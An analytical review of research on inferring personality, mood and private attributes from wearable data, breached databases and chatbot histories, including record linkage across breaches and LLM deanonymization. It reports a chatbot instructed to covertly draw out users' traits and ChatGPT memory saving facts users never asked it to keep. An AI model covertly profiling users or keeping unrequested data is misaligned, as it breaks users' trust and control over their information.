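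*Predicting Empathy and Other Mental States During VR Sessions* similarly reports that, in virtual reality, models using wearable sensor data can classify psychological states well within one person but generalise poorly to others.

Someone who steals only sensor data can't train a personal model, because that requires repeated mood reports from the person it is about. Even the shared model in the depression study was trained on earlier scores from the same students, so it may be less accurate for strangers.

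### Moods, traits and manipulation

A manipulator could use people's traits to choose whom to approach and their present mood to choose when. Mood may matter more to the manipulator, because a message arrives at a particular moment. A usually calm person may make a hasty decision an hour after getting bad news, while someone high in neuroticism may be having a good day.

Days when someone's mood is unusual would be the most useful to detect. *Estimating individualized daily self-reported affect with wearable sensors* (Yan, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2019) found that people's daily mood reports mostly stay close to their average, with a few large departures that may follow unusual events. A model that always predicts someone's usual mood can therefore have a small average error, yet miss every day on which they are unusually upset.

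Information about moods also goes out of date quickly, so last year's heart rates from a leaked database don't show how someone feels tonight. Exploiting a mood requires live data, which an app's operator might have, and an accurate model. For strangers in the Korean study, a model picking out moments of high stress would be right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random timing. A fraudster already talking to the victim has easier options, such as asking how they are or frightening them with a story about an emptied bank account.

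The radar and eye-tracking studies don't show whether people with low emotional intelligence are easier to defraud, because they didn't expose anyone to phishing or any other scam. They also predicted how people rate their own emotional skills. Noticing that a stranger's affection is false seems closer to ability emotional intelligence, which self-ratings track only weakly. People who are too confident about reading others might even be easier to fool. To find out, researchers would have to measure both self-rated and ability emotional intelligence, then record who responds to realistic fake messages.

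### When the AI system takes the test

"Emotionally intelligent AI" usually means a system that responds well to emotions, not one that can measure a person's emotional intelligence. For example, criminals who advertise a romance-scam service as emotionally intelligent are promoting the messages it writes.

Researchers give language models ability tests because self-report questionnaires are unsuitable for them, as *EmoBench* (2024) explains. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test of understanding emotions on which GPT-4 scored 117, higher than 89 percent of the people who took it. Some of the models seemed to reach their answers differently from people, even when their scores were similar.

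Results for speech are less impressive. In *EmoS* (2026), which tests models that work with spoken language, people averaged 84.8 out of 100 and guessing gave 26.4. GPT-4o-Audio scored 54.1, and the best existing open model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 50.6. One model did no better than guessing. GPT-4o-Audio's scores on the ten parts of the test ranged from 33 to 76, while people's ranged from 78.5 to 92. GPT-4o-Audio is now an old model, and newer ones may do much better.

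The two tests are too different to show whether models have improved or declined, but they suggest that a high score on one emotional task doesn't guarantee a high score on another. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) similarly describes a split between perception, cognition and interaction.

None of these scores measures how accurately a model could rate a person. Choosing the best reply to a grieving friend requires understanding the situation, but estimating that friend's emotional intelligence requires evidence of how they usually behave or how well they solve emotional problems, and a way to compare them with other people.

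## Research on leaked and breached records

Breached databases can hold years of evidence about how people behave, but they rarely include personality scores. Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether a breach exposed their details, sorts exposed data into about 160 types, including private messages, purchases, browsing histories, drug habits, political views, AI prompts and IQ levels. Personality traits are not on the list, although "survey results" could cover an exposed test database like myPersonality's.

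Breaches rarely expose the most revealing kinds of data. Of 674 breaches in the site's catalogue, only two exposed political views, two exposed drug habits and three exposed chat logs. But the two that exposed political views covered about 51 million accounts.

### Stated and inferred attributes

Some attributes are written in a record, while others have to be inferred from it.

| Record | What it contains | What someone would have to infer |
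| --- | --- | --- |
| Dating profile | Sexual orientation, relationship status or drinking habits, as the user described them | Whether the description is true and why the person joined |
| Purchases | What someone bought, when, and for how much | Whether they bought it for themselves, and whether a pattern reflects impulsiveness or a tight budget |
| Private messages | Opinions, plans and complaints in the person's own words | Lasting traits, from words meant for a particular reader |
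| Location trail | Where a device was and when | Who carried it and what they were doing there |
| Password | A string of characters, sometimes with a name or a date | Nearly everything about its owner's character |

A blackmailer can read someone's sexual orientation directly from a dating profile that states it, and will be wrong only if the profile is false. When someone infers neuroticism from purchases, errors can come from both the data and the model.

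Even an attribute stated in a record may reveal less than it seems to. *Who Decides Who Doesn't Deserve Privacy* (2026), by Have I Been Pwned founder Troy Hunt, gives examples from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Some members had joined while single and married later, and others were trying to catch a cheating spouse. Some accounts used a person's name and email address without their consent.

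### Who used Ashley Madison

In July 2015, hackers broke into Ashley Madison and demanded that its parent company close the site. When the company refused, they published the data. Dolan (2026) writes in *The psychology of Ashley Madison and the science of online infidelity* that the breach exposed 37 million people's details, including names, home addresses and credit card numbers. The site had sold a $19 service that was supposed to delete a user's data but didn't.

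The breach interested social scientists because most research on infidelity relies on people admitting to it. Kodi Arfer and Jason Jones used the data to study whether political party predicted use of the site. They searched the 2012 voter rolls of five American states, which covered about 49 million people, for voters whose names and addresses matched a card payment to the site. If a payment matched several voters, they counted none of them. They also excluded voters whose only payment was to delete an account, because someone else might have created it. This left 76,875 voters, or 1 in 635.

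Democrats were the least likely to have paid in all five states. Libertarians were the most likely in the four states where the rolls listed them, with a rate of at least 1 in 300. Republicans and unaffiliated voters were in between. Democrats were still the least likely and Libertarians the most likely after Arfer and Jones adjusted for state, age and gender. Gender made a much bigger difference than party. About 1 in 301 men had paid, compared with 1 in 8,686 women, partly because the site charged men some fees that it didn't charge women.

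Arfer and Jones call this perhaps the strongest evidence yet that people with more conservative sexual values are more sexually deviant in practice. That claim goes well beyond their data, which included people's party registration but not their views on sex. They also had no data on marriage or income. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to be married and tend to be wealthier, and both could make someone more likely to pay for the site.

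Another problem is that very few affairs involve Ashley Madison. In a national survey, 17 percent of Americans said they had had extramarital sex, while fewer than 0.2 percent of the voters had paid the site. Democrats might have just as many affairs but meet their partners elsewhere. Arfer and Jones acknowledge this, and Neuroskeptic, in *The Ethics of Research on Leaked Data*, gives it as the main reason not to rely much on the results.

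The missing income data matter because income seems to be closely related to use of the site. Dolan describes a study that mapped the billing addresses of more than 700,000 paying subscribers and found that income was the leading predictor. Areas with more religious congregations had fewer subscribers. This fits poorly with the theory that strict values lead to more cheating, but it doesn't contradict the result for parties, because a pattern across areas may not hold for the people who live in them.

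### Infidelity and misconduct at work

*Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used the same breach to test whether people who pay for an infidelity site are also more likely to break rules at work. The study compared people who had a record of misconduct with similar people who didn't. The police officers in the misconduct group, for example, had at least one upheld complaint or at least five complaints of any kind between 2010 and 2018.

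| People with misconduct records or facing fraud charges | Comparison group | Paid users, first group | Paid users, comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 960 Chicago police officers | Officers of similar age and experience in the same district | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,319 financial advisers | Advisers with similar experience at the same firm in the same county | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 613 defendants in fraud cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Financial advisers of similar age in the same county | 4.1% | 2.3% |
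| 569 of these defendants | Chief executives and finance chiefs of similar age at nearby companies | 4.0% | 1.8% |

The fourth setting was public companies, about 5.6 percent of which faced a shareholder lawsuit or had to correct their accounts in a given year. The rate was about twice as high, a difference of 5.6 percentage points, when the chief executive or finance chief had paid for Ashley Madison.

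"More than twice as likely in four professions" would overstate these results. The ratio for SEC defendants is only 1.8 when they are compared with financial advisers, and the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. The result for companies concerns what happened at the firm, which the executive may not have caused.

Griffin and colleagues checked several other explanations. If a company's culture encouraged both affairs and fraud, other senior executives' use of the site should also have been linked to corporate misconduct, but it wasn't. The association was also at least as strong among advisers whose first recorded misconduct came in 2015 or later, so it doesn't depend on repeat offenders.

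The police officers were matched on district, age and experience but not on marital status, which could confound the comparison. The order of events is also unclear, because the site's data end in mid-2015 and the complaints continue until 2018. An officer might have joined the site after getting into trouble at work. Griffin and colleagues say they can't fully rule out reverse causation among executives, or the possibility that unethical companies choose unethical leaders.

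They interpret their findings as supporting the classical view that virtues such as honesty affect behaviour in many settings. This would count against Mischel's doubts about broad traits. But the study didn't measure honesty, and a taste for risk could also lead someone to seek affairs and break rules at work. Paying for the site also doesn't always involve deception. Dolan cites a survey in which about 17 percent of users had a partner who consented to their using it.

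### What the difference means for one person

Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 police officers have a misconduct record. If the rates in the table apply, 29 of those 1,000 have paid for Ashley Madison, and so have 117 of the other 9,000. So 29 of the 146 paying users, or about 20 percent, have a misconduct record.

About one in five paying users had a record, twice the rate for the whole force. But a police chief who treated every paying user as a bad officer would be wrong about four out of five of them, and would miss 971 of the 1,000 officers with records.

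The study's sample was designed so that half the officers had misconduct records. In that sample, the correlation between paying for the site and having a record was only about .06. The study's statistical model also had little predictive power for police officers. Its pseudo-R² was 0.003, on a scale where 0 means the model predicts nothing and values close to 1 mean it is nearly perfect.

Employers also have better evidence. Griffin and colleagues cite research finding that financial advisers with past misconduct are five times as likely to offend again, and records of misconduct are public in the United States. The stolen data would add a little to this, but employers would have to search through employees' private lives to use it.

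### Passwords, purchases and locations

People choose their own passwords, so it seems plausible that passwords reflect personality. In *Computer Password Choice and Personality Traits Among College Students* (2004), Brown and Callis proposed that passwords could become a personality test for the 21st century. They asked 68 students what types of password they used and gave them a Big Five test. A study this small is likely to miss a correlation much below .3.

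Kennison and Chan-Tin (2023), in *Personality and Cognitive Factors in Password Security Behaviors*, asked 444 students to make up passwords for imaginary banking, email and social media accounts. Students who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition, created stronger passwords. The correlations ranged from .16 to .27, so the trait explains at most about 7 percent of the variance in password strength. Students who often forgot things in daily life made slightly weaker passwords for banking and email. The volunteers knew that researchers would read their passwords, so the results might differ for real accounts.

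Leaked databases contain real passwords, but usually no psychological measurements. In *Age and Gender Impact on Password Hygiene*, Juozapavičius, Brilingaitė and colleagues (2022) analysed a leaked customer database from CityBee, a Lithuanian car-sharing company. They recovered the passwords of 102,120 people and could confirm most of their ages and genders from official identity numbers. On average, men had stronger passwords than women and older people had weaker ones, but these differences were small. If passwords are so weakly related to age and gender, they are unlikely to be a good measure of agreeableness.

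Purchases are more promising because there are so many of them. *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021) uses 4.5 million spending records from 6,408 people, about 700 each, along with their scores on a 30-statement Big Five questionnaire. Researchers can use both to train and test a model, but a thief would usually have only the spending records.

The 2025 breach of the location-data company Gravy Analytics involved stolen sensor data. A location trail can show where someone sleeps, works and worships, so exposing it may endanger them. It is also hard to anonymize. One study of phone data found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of people. But a unique trail may still be of little use for estimating someone's traits, as movement data were in the German smartphone study.

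No published study appears to have estimated personality from breached records and checked the estimates against the same people's test scores, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have shown that models can predict some traits modestly well from similar records that volunteers supplied, and that some behaviour in breached records is weakly related to other behaviour. Neither result shows how accurate a personality profile from a breach would be, but it would probably be less accurate than those in the volunteer studies, because a breach usually contains one company's records and the data may be years old.

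### Combining breaches

One breach may contain someone's income, another their family details and a third their dating site account. Anyone who can link these records can learn much more about that person than any single breach reveals.

Schneier on Security's *Collating Hacked Data Sets* (2020) describes a project in which two Harvard undergraduates combined stolen datasets with public information. In less than ten seconds, one of them produced a list of more than 1,000 wealthy, married parents who also had a username or password on a cheating website. A criminal could use such a search to find victims without having anyone in mind beforehand or estimating anyone's personality.

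A reader of the blog objected that two accounts with the same password don't necessarily belong to the same person. The objection is clearly right for common passwords. In the CityBee database, 15.7 percent of records shared a password with at least one other record, even though nearly all of them belonged to different customers.

One of the students replied that they had linked accounts by email address, not by password. That is much more reliable, though she acknowledged that family members sometimes share an address. Hunt points out that people can also sign up with someone else's address, so some of the 1,000 people on the list may never have visited the cheating site.

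Unusual passwords can still be useful for linking accounts. A match on a long random password is strong evidence that two accounts have the same owner, or at least owners who know each other, while a match on "123456" means almost nothing because thousands of people use it.

In 2017, two computer scientists studied a leaked set of 130 million encrypted passwords and, without decrypting any of them, linked different usernames and email addresses that seemed to belong to the same person. The links were more accurate when the passwords were stronger, so someone who uses one strong password everywhere is easier to trace between accounts than someone who uses "123456". The researchers also showed that comparing several leaked databases could reveal who was behind a secret and potentially embarrassing account.

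Martens, Kindhauser and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Aggregated Leaks on Privacy*, estimated how well linking might work on a larger scale. They generated artificial records based on the size and contents of 661 real leaks, so they knew which records belonged to the same imaginary person. Their method found 85 percent of the true links, and 91 percent of the links it made were correct. It found a larger share of a person's records as the number of leaks grew. Email addresses were the most useful clue, but in some tests the method still found up to 60 percent of a person's records without them.

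These figures are probably optimistic because the artificial records had no typing errors or missing values, and the researchers had to guess how common many details were. Many of the errors came from merging the records of two people, which would produce a profile that doesn't accurately describe either person.

Combined databases already exist outside research. Pollock (2026), in *Social Insecurity*, reports that the security company UpGuard found one exposed online in January 2026. The email addresses and passwords in it numbered roughly 3 billion, and Social Security numbers appeared in about 2.7 billion records. There are far fewer Americans than that, so many of the records must be duplicates or false. UpGuard confirmed that at least some of the data were real, and thinks someone probably assembled the database from earlier breaches.

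### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Databases are harder to link when they have no email addresses or passwords in common. Someone may post on a forum under an invented name but mention their job, their city and a conference they attended. An investigator could sometimes identify the writer from these details, but until recently this took too long to do for thousands of people.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify anonymous users automatically. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their forum profiles to their LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave a model a description of each person. The model correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to guess in the remaining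 cases, so about 90 percent of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

These people were easier to identify than most. They had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they probably weren't careful about what else they revealed. In a more realistic test, the researchers used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The model appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and got two wrong. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves, so the numbers are uncertain.

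Lermen and colleagues used public posts and interviews, not breached records, but the same ability could put names to leaked chats or forum messages. A name gives whoever has the data a way to contact the person and makes it easier to find more of their records in other breaches. It doesn't by itself make a personality estimate more accurate.

### The dispute over using stolen data

Researchers who use breached data usually argue that the harm has already happened. Arfer and Jones write that forbidding its use would be "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". They argue that the data were already public, that journalists had written about them, and that people could at least learn something from the crime. Griffin and colleagues say that they consulted lawyers and that the press and other academics often use hacked data. Juozapavičius and colleagues say that they published only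 aggregate statistics, that the passwords were old, and that criminals could already have calculated the same figures.

There is also a scientific argument for using such data, since breached records show what people did when they didn't expect anyone to study them. People lie about affairs in surveys, and few would agree to give a researcher their real passwords.

The main objection to this research is that the people in the data never agreed to take part. Neuroskeptic worries that publishing such studies may be "rubbing salt into the wound" of people whom the breach exposed. Hunt describes how, after the Ashley Madison breach, websites published members' identities, churches contacted their spouses, and an Australian radio station invited listeners to check whether their partners were in the data. Marriages ended, people lost their jobs, and some died. Have I Been Pwned does not let the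 public search for other people in this breach or in others that could cause similar harm.

Hunt argues against exposing individuals, which these researchers didn't do. Nobody can learn from a table of payment rates by political party whether their neighbour had an account.

The argument that stolen data is already public is weaker when researchers match the records to other data. Griffin and colleagues believe they may have been the first to search systematically for professionals in the Ashley Madison data, and they found no news stories naming the executives they identified. Their work therefore created a new and very sensitive list, which someone else could steal. An ethics board exempted Arfer and Jones's study from review because it involved no new data collection and no contact with the people in it. That reasoning makes sense for counting records in a public file, but it does not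 account for the new information that matching produces.

Some researchers have decided against using stolen data. Martens and colleagues planned to study real leaks, and still think this would have been more useful, but concluded that the risks to themselves and their institution were too great. They used artificial data instead, which protected real people but left them unable to check many of their assumptions.

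Personality researchers could avoid most of this conflict by asking volunteers to take a Big Five test and let them search for the volunteers' own details in known breaches. The volunteers would not be typical of everyone in those breaches, and their records might mention other people who hadn't consented. But the study would provide the ground truth currently missing, without studying people who never agreed to it.

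## Language models that read personality from private text

Language models have made it much easier to estimate people's personalities from what they write. Kosinski and colleagues needed questionnaire scores from tens of thousands of people to build their model of Facebook Likes. With zero-shot prediction, someone can ask a language model for a rating without collecting any scores. The same request works on public posts, a stolen mailbox or an archive of chats.

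A language model can easily produce a personality score from a text, but an accurate score is harder to get. *LEX-EC* (2026) examines such predictions and gives two examples from students introducing themselves to a class. One student mentioned playing sports and spending time with friends and family, and the model predicted high extraversion. The other wrote only about work and study, and the model predicted low extraversion, with the explanation that the post had no "social or outgoing language". Both predictions were correct. But many outgoing people would also write about their studies in a class introduction, and the explanation would sound just as convincing if the prediction were wrong.

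### Reading Facebook posts

An early test, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, used posts from 1,000 myPersonality users who had completed a 100-statement questionnaire. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each user's latest 200 status updates in batches of 20. The models rated each batch from 1 to 5 on every trait, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

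The two models' ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at .29 on average. GPT-4's ratings correlated at .31, which explains about 10 percent of the variance and places about 60 percent of people on the correct side of the average. Earlier models trained on posts and questionnaire scores averaged .37, so the language models were slightly less accurate, but they needed no such training.

The correlations rose with more posts, but most were near their maximum well before the models had read all 200. A thief with ten years of someone's posts may therefore learn little more about their personality than one with a few months' worth.

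### Why asking works better than reading

A chatbot can prompt someone to write new text as well as analyze what they have already written. For *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4 in February 2024. The participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. Afterwards they completed a 60-statement Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4 rated their personalities from the transcripts.

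The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions. The last column of the table shows how often a prediction would place someone on the correct side of the average, calculated the same way as before.

| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Range across traits | Correct side of average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw out the user's Big Five traits without revealing this | .443 | .245 to .640 | 65% |
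| Get to know the user | .218 | .066 to .373 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | .117 | -.004 to .209 | 54% |

Asking people about themselves works better than reading their ordinary messages, which contain only what they needed to say at the time. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gives no sign of whether they worry a lot. If a chatbot asks how they handled a recent mistake, the answer provides evidence about neuroticism. The chatbot can also ask everyone the same question and follow up on vague answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one method in which the model presents a questionnaire item, interprets the reply, and uses it to decide what to ask next.

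*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* tested this approach with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants had 20 short conversations, four for each trait, about questions such as whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after a tiring day. The resulting scores correlated with those from a 50-statement questionnaire, with correlations ranging from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. With only 33 participants, the true correlation for extraversion could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .8.

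Someone who tells a chatbot that they would rather be alone is describing themselves, much as they would on a form. Part of the correlation is therefore agreement between two self-descriptions given within a short time and perhaps in the same mood. That agreement doesn't show that the chatbot inferred anything about people that they didn't already know.

Asking also requires contact with the person. A thief with an old mailbox can only read it, while a chatbot's operator can steer the conversation. Users may not notice the steering. In the study by Peters and colleagues, people found the chatbot that was secretly assessing them about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the one that was only getting to know them.

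### Whether newer models are more accurate

Results from 2026 vary too much to show a general rise in accuracy. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial models score people from recordings of their spontaneous thoughts or from daily video diaries. Agreement between the models' scores and self-reports equalled or exceeded several established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best, probably because some of their errors cancelled out.

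The University of Michigan announced that the AI scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did. Later in the announcement, the university says the study did not test how AI compares with friends' or family's judgments. The comparison seems to be with other studies, in which friends and family rated different people. The AI study included only a little over 160 people.

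Two larger tests were much less favourable. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score the personalities of 518 people from interviews about their daily lives, difficult experiences and ways of coping. The correlations between its scores and questionnaire scores ranged from -.09 for extraversion to .16 for conscientiousness. Telling the model to reason before answering made almost no difference. In *From Tasks to Traits* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 363 people from brief group discussions like those employers use to assess applicants. Its correlations for the Big Five ranged from .07 to .20.

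The group discussions may have contained little evidence of personality, because trained people who read 100 of the transcripts did worse than the model on most traits. The near-zero correlations for the interviews are harder to explain, since participants spoke almost 3,000 words on average. Their questionnaire had only two statements per trait, with reliabilities between about .43 and .69, but this can't account for such low correlations. If the model's scores correlated with the underlying traits at .40, the observed correlations would be about .26 to .33. The prompts may have mattered. Wright and colleagues asked the models to answer personality questions as each person would, while Zhu and colleagues asked for trait scores directly.

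Training appeared to help a great deal with the interviews. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was .72 for conscientiousness, .63 for agreeableness and -.14 for openness. For extraversion, it was .39 in one run and .17 in the other.

The high figures may partly reflect differences between groups of participants. The participants came from five earlier studies of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, students, and other adults, and the interview questions varied between studies. A model could easily distinguish a firefighter from a student, and if the groups differed in average conscientiousness, identifying someone's group would help predict their score. A simpler model in the same study reached .58 for conscientiousness after training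 on only 82 people and did worse with more data, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Measuring accuracy within each group would be a better test.

Testing whether newer models are better at this requires giving old and new models the same texts. The Facebook study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. Their average correlations were .27 and .31, and the difference was not statistically significant for any single trait. None of the 2026 tests used the strongest models available at the end of that year. For now, the kind of text and the way a model obtains it seem to matter more than the model's age.

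### Personality in ordinary chat histories

Everyday chatbot conversations most resemble the "helpful assistant" condition, where accuracy was lowest. Cögendez and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied such conversations on a much larger scale, with 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify each user as low, middle or high on each trait.

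The model did better than its baseline only for some combinations of trait and topic, such as extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection. The extraversion result makes sense, because people reveal more about their social lives in those chats than when they ask for a table to be reformatted. A large archive may contain only a few conversations that reveal much about personality.

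According to Euronews, the model predicted agreeableness and emotional stability particularly well but conscientiousness poorly, and it worked better with longer chat histories. The agreeableness result is surprising because phone data predict that trait very poorly. Chats may show how someone talks about other people, which call logs don't. But baseline accuracy may differ between traits, so the trait with the highest accuracy isn't necessarily the one where the model improved most on the baseline.

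The researchers consider the risk to individuals small but see "major risks at large scale", such as disinformation campaigns. Their accuracy figures support the claim about individuals. The large-scale risk also depends on whether messages that match people's traits are more persuasive.

### What redaction leaves behind

Organisations that share chat records often remove names and personal details first. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much this hides about users. With consent, they collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

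A language model found personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages that people sent to ChatGPT, most often about work or education, habits, and moods. Direct statements about age or gender were much rarer, with 1.5 percent of the flagged messages classified as being about age and 0.3 percent about gender.

The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to find messages that directly stated someone's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed them. They then asked the same model to infer each user's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes, weighted by class size. The last two columns give the share of correct answers, calculated from the paper's results for each class.

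| Attribute | F1, always guessing the most common class | F1, conventional trained model | F1, language model | Correct, most common class | Correct, language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |

Language may partly explain the result for country, since Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, which is not a main language in any of the other three countries. The paper is also inconsistent about whether place names were removed. Its introduction describes software that removed them, but according to its methods section, the software's output was used only to count disclosures. If the place names stayed in, the model may have had quite direct evidence of where people lived.

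A more basic weakness of redaction is that many harmless messages can together suggest something that none of them states. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with politics in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They chose about 1,000 Reddit users popular in a conservative forum and about 1,000 popular in a Democratic one, then had GPT-4o guess each user's side from their comments in forums about other subjects.

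The model's F1 score was 0.61 when it guessed from a user's comments in a single non-political forum, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined the model's most confident guesses for each user. Discussions of religion, economics and health were more revealing than those of sports, music or fashion. Even references to Taylor Swift or Tesla helped, because people's attitudes to them have become linked to politics.

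GPT-4o also did better than most of the conventional models the researchers had trained for this task. However, the Reddit users were committed partisans, with equal numbers on each side, so the method would probably be less accurate in a general population, where many people have mixed views or little interest in politics.

These studies show that chats can still reveal information about someone after their statements about themselves are deleted, but not that redacted chats reveal neuroticism as readily as country or political party.

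### Stereotypes behind the hits and errors

Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four common stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with the United States, and contemporary interests with young people.

The model applies the stereotype that people who ask about Linux are male, so it is right about the men who ask and wrong about the women. It correctly identified the gender of 89 percent of the men but only 50 percent of the women. It didn't identify the correct age group for any of the 59 users aged 45 or over, and it treated an interest in 3D modelling software as a sign of youth.

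A model's explanation doesn't always describe how it reached its answer, but its errors also fit the stereotypes. The model placed only 53 percent of Pakistani users and 75 percent of Nigerians in the right country. In one run, it named a country outside the study 124 times, and 113 of those answers were the United States or Britain.

The paper sometimes overstates how many of the misplaced Nigerians and Pakistanis the model mistook for Americans or Britons, implying that it was all of them. The model misplaced about 140 of them but gave only 113 American or British answers for all four countries combined. It also labelled about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian.

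The stereotypes also complicate the claim that chats expose people quickly. Among users whom the model correctly and consistently identified as men or women, it needed the first 5 percent of messages for the typical man and the first 20 percent for the typical woman. But a model that labels users as men until something suggests otherwise will be right about men immediately, without using any information from their messages.

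A correct guess based on a stereotype takes away the privacy that redaction was supposed to provide, and an incorrect one may give someone a false profile. A 50-year-old Nigerian engineer might see advertisements aimed at young Americans, which is mostly a nuisance, but the same mistake would matter more in a decision about a job or a loan.

Similar problems may affect personality scores. In the Facebook study, women rated themselves higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism, on which their scores for men and women did not differ significantly. The models ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women, but on several traits their scores were further from people's own answers for men than for women. A recruiter who ranked men and women together by these scores could therefore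 favour women on conscientiousness even if the applicants' questionnaire scores were the same. Peters and colleagues found few such differences in live conversations, though they call that analysis preliminary.

### Profiles that fit together too well

Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted the correlations between people's answers to different personality questions better than most laypeople and academic experts did. These correlations describe people in general, so a language model that draws on them can make a profile of one person sound more accurate than it is.

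In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 816 Chinese people's answers to a 20-statement Big Five questionnaire. The models then predicted each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and coping. The researchers compared the correlations between these characteristics in the predicted answers with those in people's real answers.

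The real and predicted correlations followed very similar patterns. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the real correlations explained 92 percent of the variation in the predicted ones, but the predicted correlations were about 1.42 times as strong. Two characteristics that correlated at .40 among the real people would typically correlate at about .57 in the model's predictions.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models answer like ideal participants who never misread a question or click carelessly. Random mistakes weaken correlations, as Spearman's correction assumes. When the researchers removed people who had answered very quickly, the correlations among the rest were about 8 percent stronger. This supports their explanation but accounts for only a small part of the difference.

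Another likely reason is that the models had only 20 answers to work from. Suppose two people give the same 20 answers, but one has become good at handling stress through years of emergency nursing. A model given only those answers has no basis for predicting different stress levels for them. Real people have many such peculiarities, which weaken the links between their characteristics. The predictions leave out most of these peculiarities, so the predicted people are more consistent than real ones.

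The paper's figure of 92 percent describes a pattern across 816 people, so it doesn't support the conclusion that language models can "precisely predict" individuals' traits. A model could reproduce the pattern very well and still be wrong about many of those people. The models that exaggerated most also predicted individuals' scores best, so the exaggeration isn't simply a mistake.

A written profile can have the same problem. If a model infers from someone's emails that they are anxious, it may add that they sleep badly, avoid risks, dislike conflict and need reassurance. Each addition is plausible because it is true of many anxious people. But if five such statements were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, all five would be true for only 17 percent of people. A reader may think the statements confirm one another because they fit together, but they all come from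 the same guess.

People's reactions to their own profiles are also an unreliable check on accuracy. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, participants rated the accuracy of both the chatbot's scores and the questionnaire's scores at about 4 out of 5. The two sets of scores had correlations of .38 to .58, so they must often have disagreed. Some participants therefore probably accepted contradictory descriptions of themselves, which the Barnum effect could explain.

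Consistent ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy. When researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same Facebook posts repeatedly, its ratings correlated with one another at .73 to .94, depending on the trait, but correlated with the users' own scores at no more than .33.

### Chatbot memory as a ready-made profile

Someone who gets into a chatbot account may not need to infer anything, because the service may already have summarised the user. ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts from conversations for later use. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 users, about nine each, drawn from the same group of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An intruder could read nine entries in a minute or two, whereas the whole group had about 179,000 conversations, or 169 per person.

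A language model classified 41 percent of the entries as containing health information, compared with 21 percent of the conversations. But most of these entries gave details such as age, gender or occupation, which the researchers counted as health information because people often mention them when asking about their health. The same model rated 82 percent of all the entries as posing no privacy risk.

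About 3.6 percent of entries posed a high or extreme risk, for example because they named a hospital or recorded a patient number. The share was almost the same for conversations, which counts against the paper's claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk information, although the information is still easier to find in a short list.

Zaman and Hoque found that fewer than 5 percent of the new entries followed a user's request for ChatGPT to remember something. They searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for spelling mistakes. This would have missed unusually worded requests, but probably too few to change the finding much. OpenAI told users on its help page at the time, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

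Saving a fact can also change its meaning. Zaman and Hoque describe how ChatGPT turned questions about temporary symptoms into lasting descriptions, such as an entry about a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough". This confuses a state with a trait. If ChatGPT did the same with a remark about a bad week at work, anyone reading the memory later might conclude that the user was an anxious person.

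These figures come from data that users donated in February 2026. The audit did not cover the memory system OpenAI has since introduced, which combines information from many conversations in the background.

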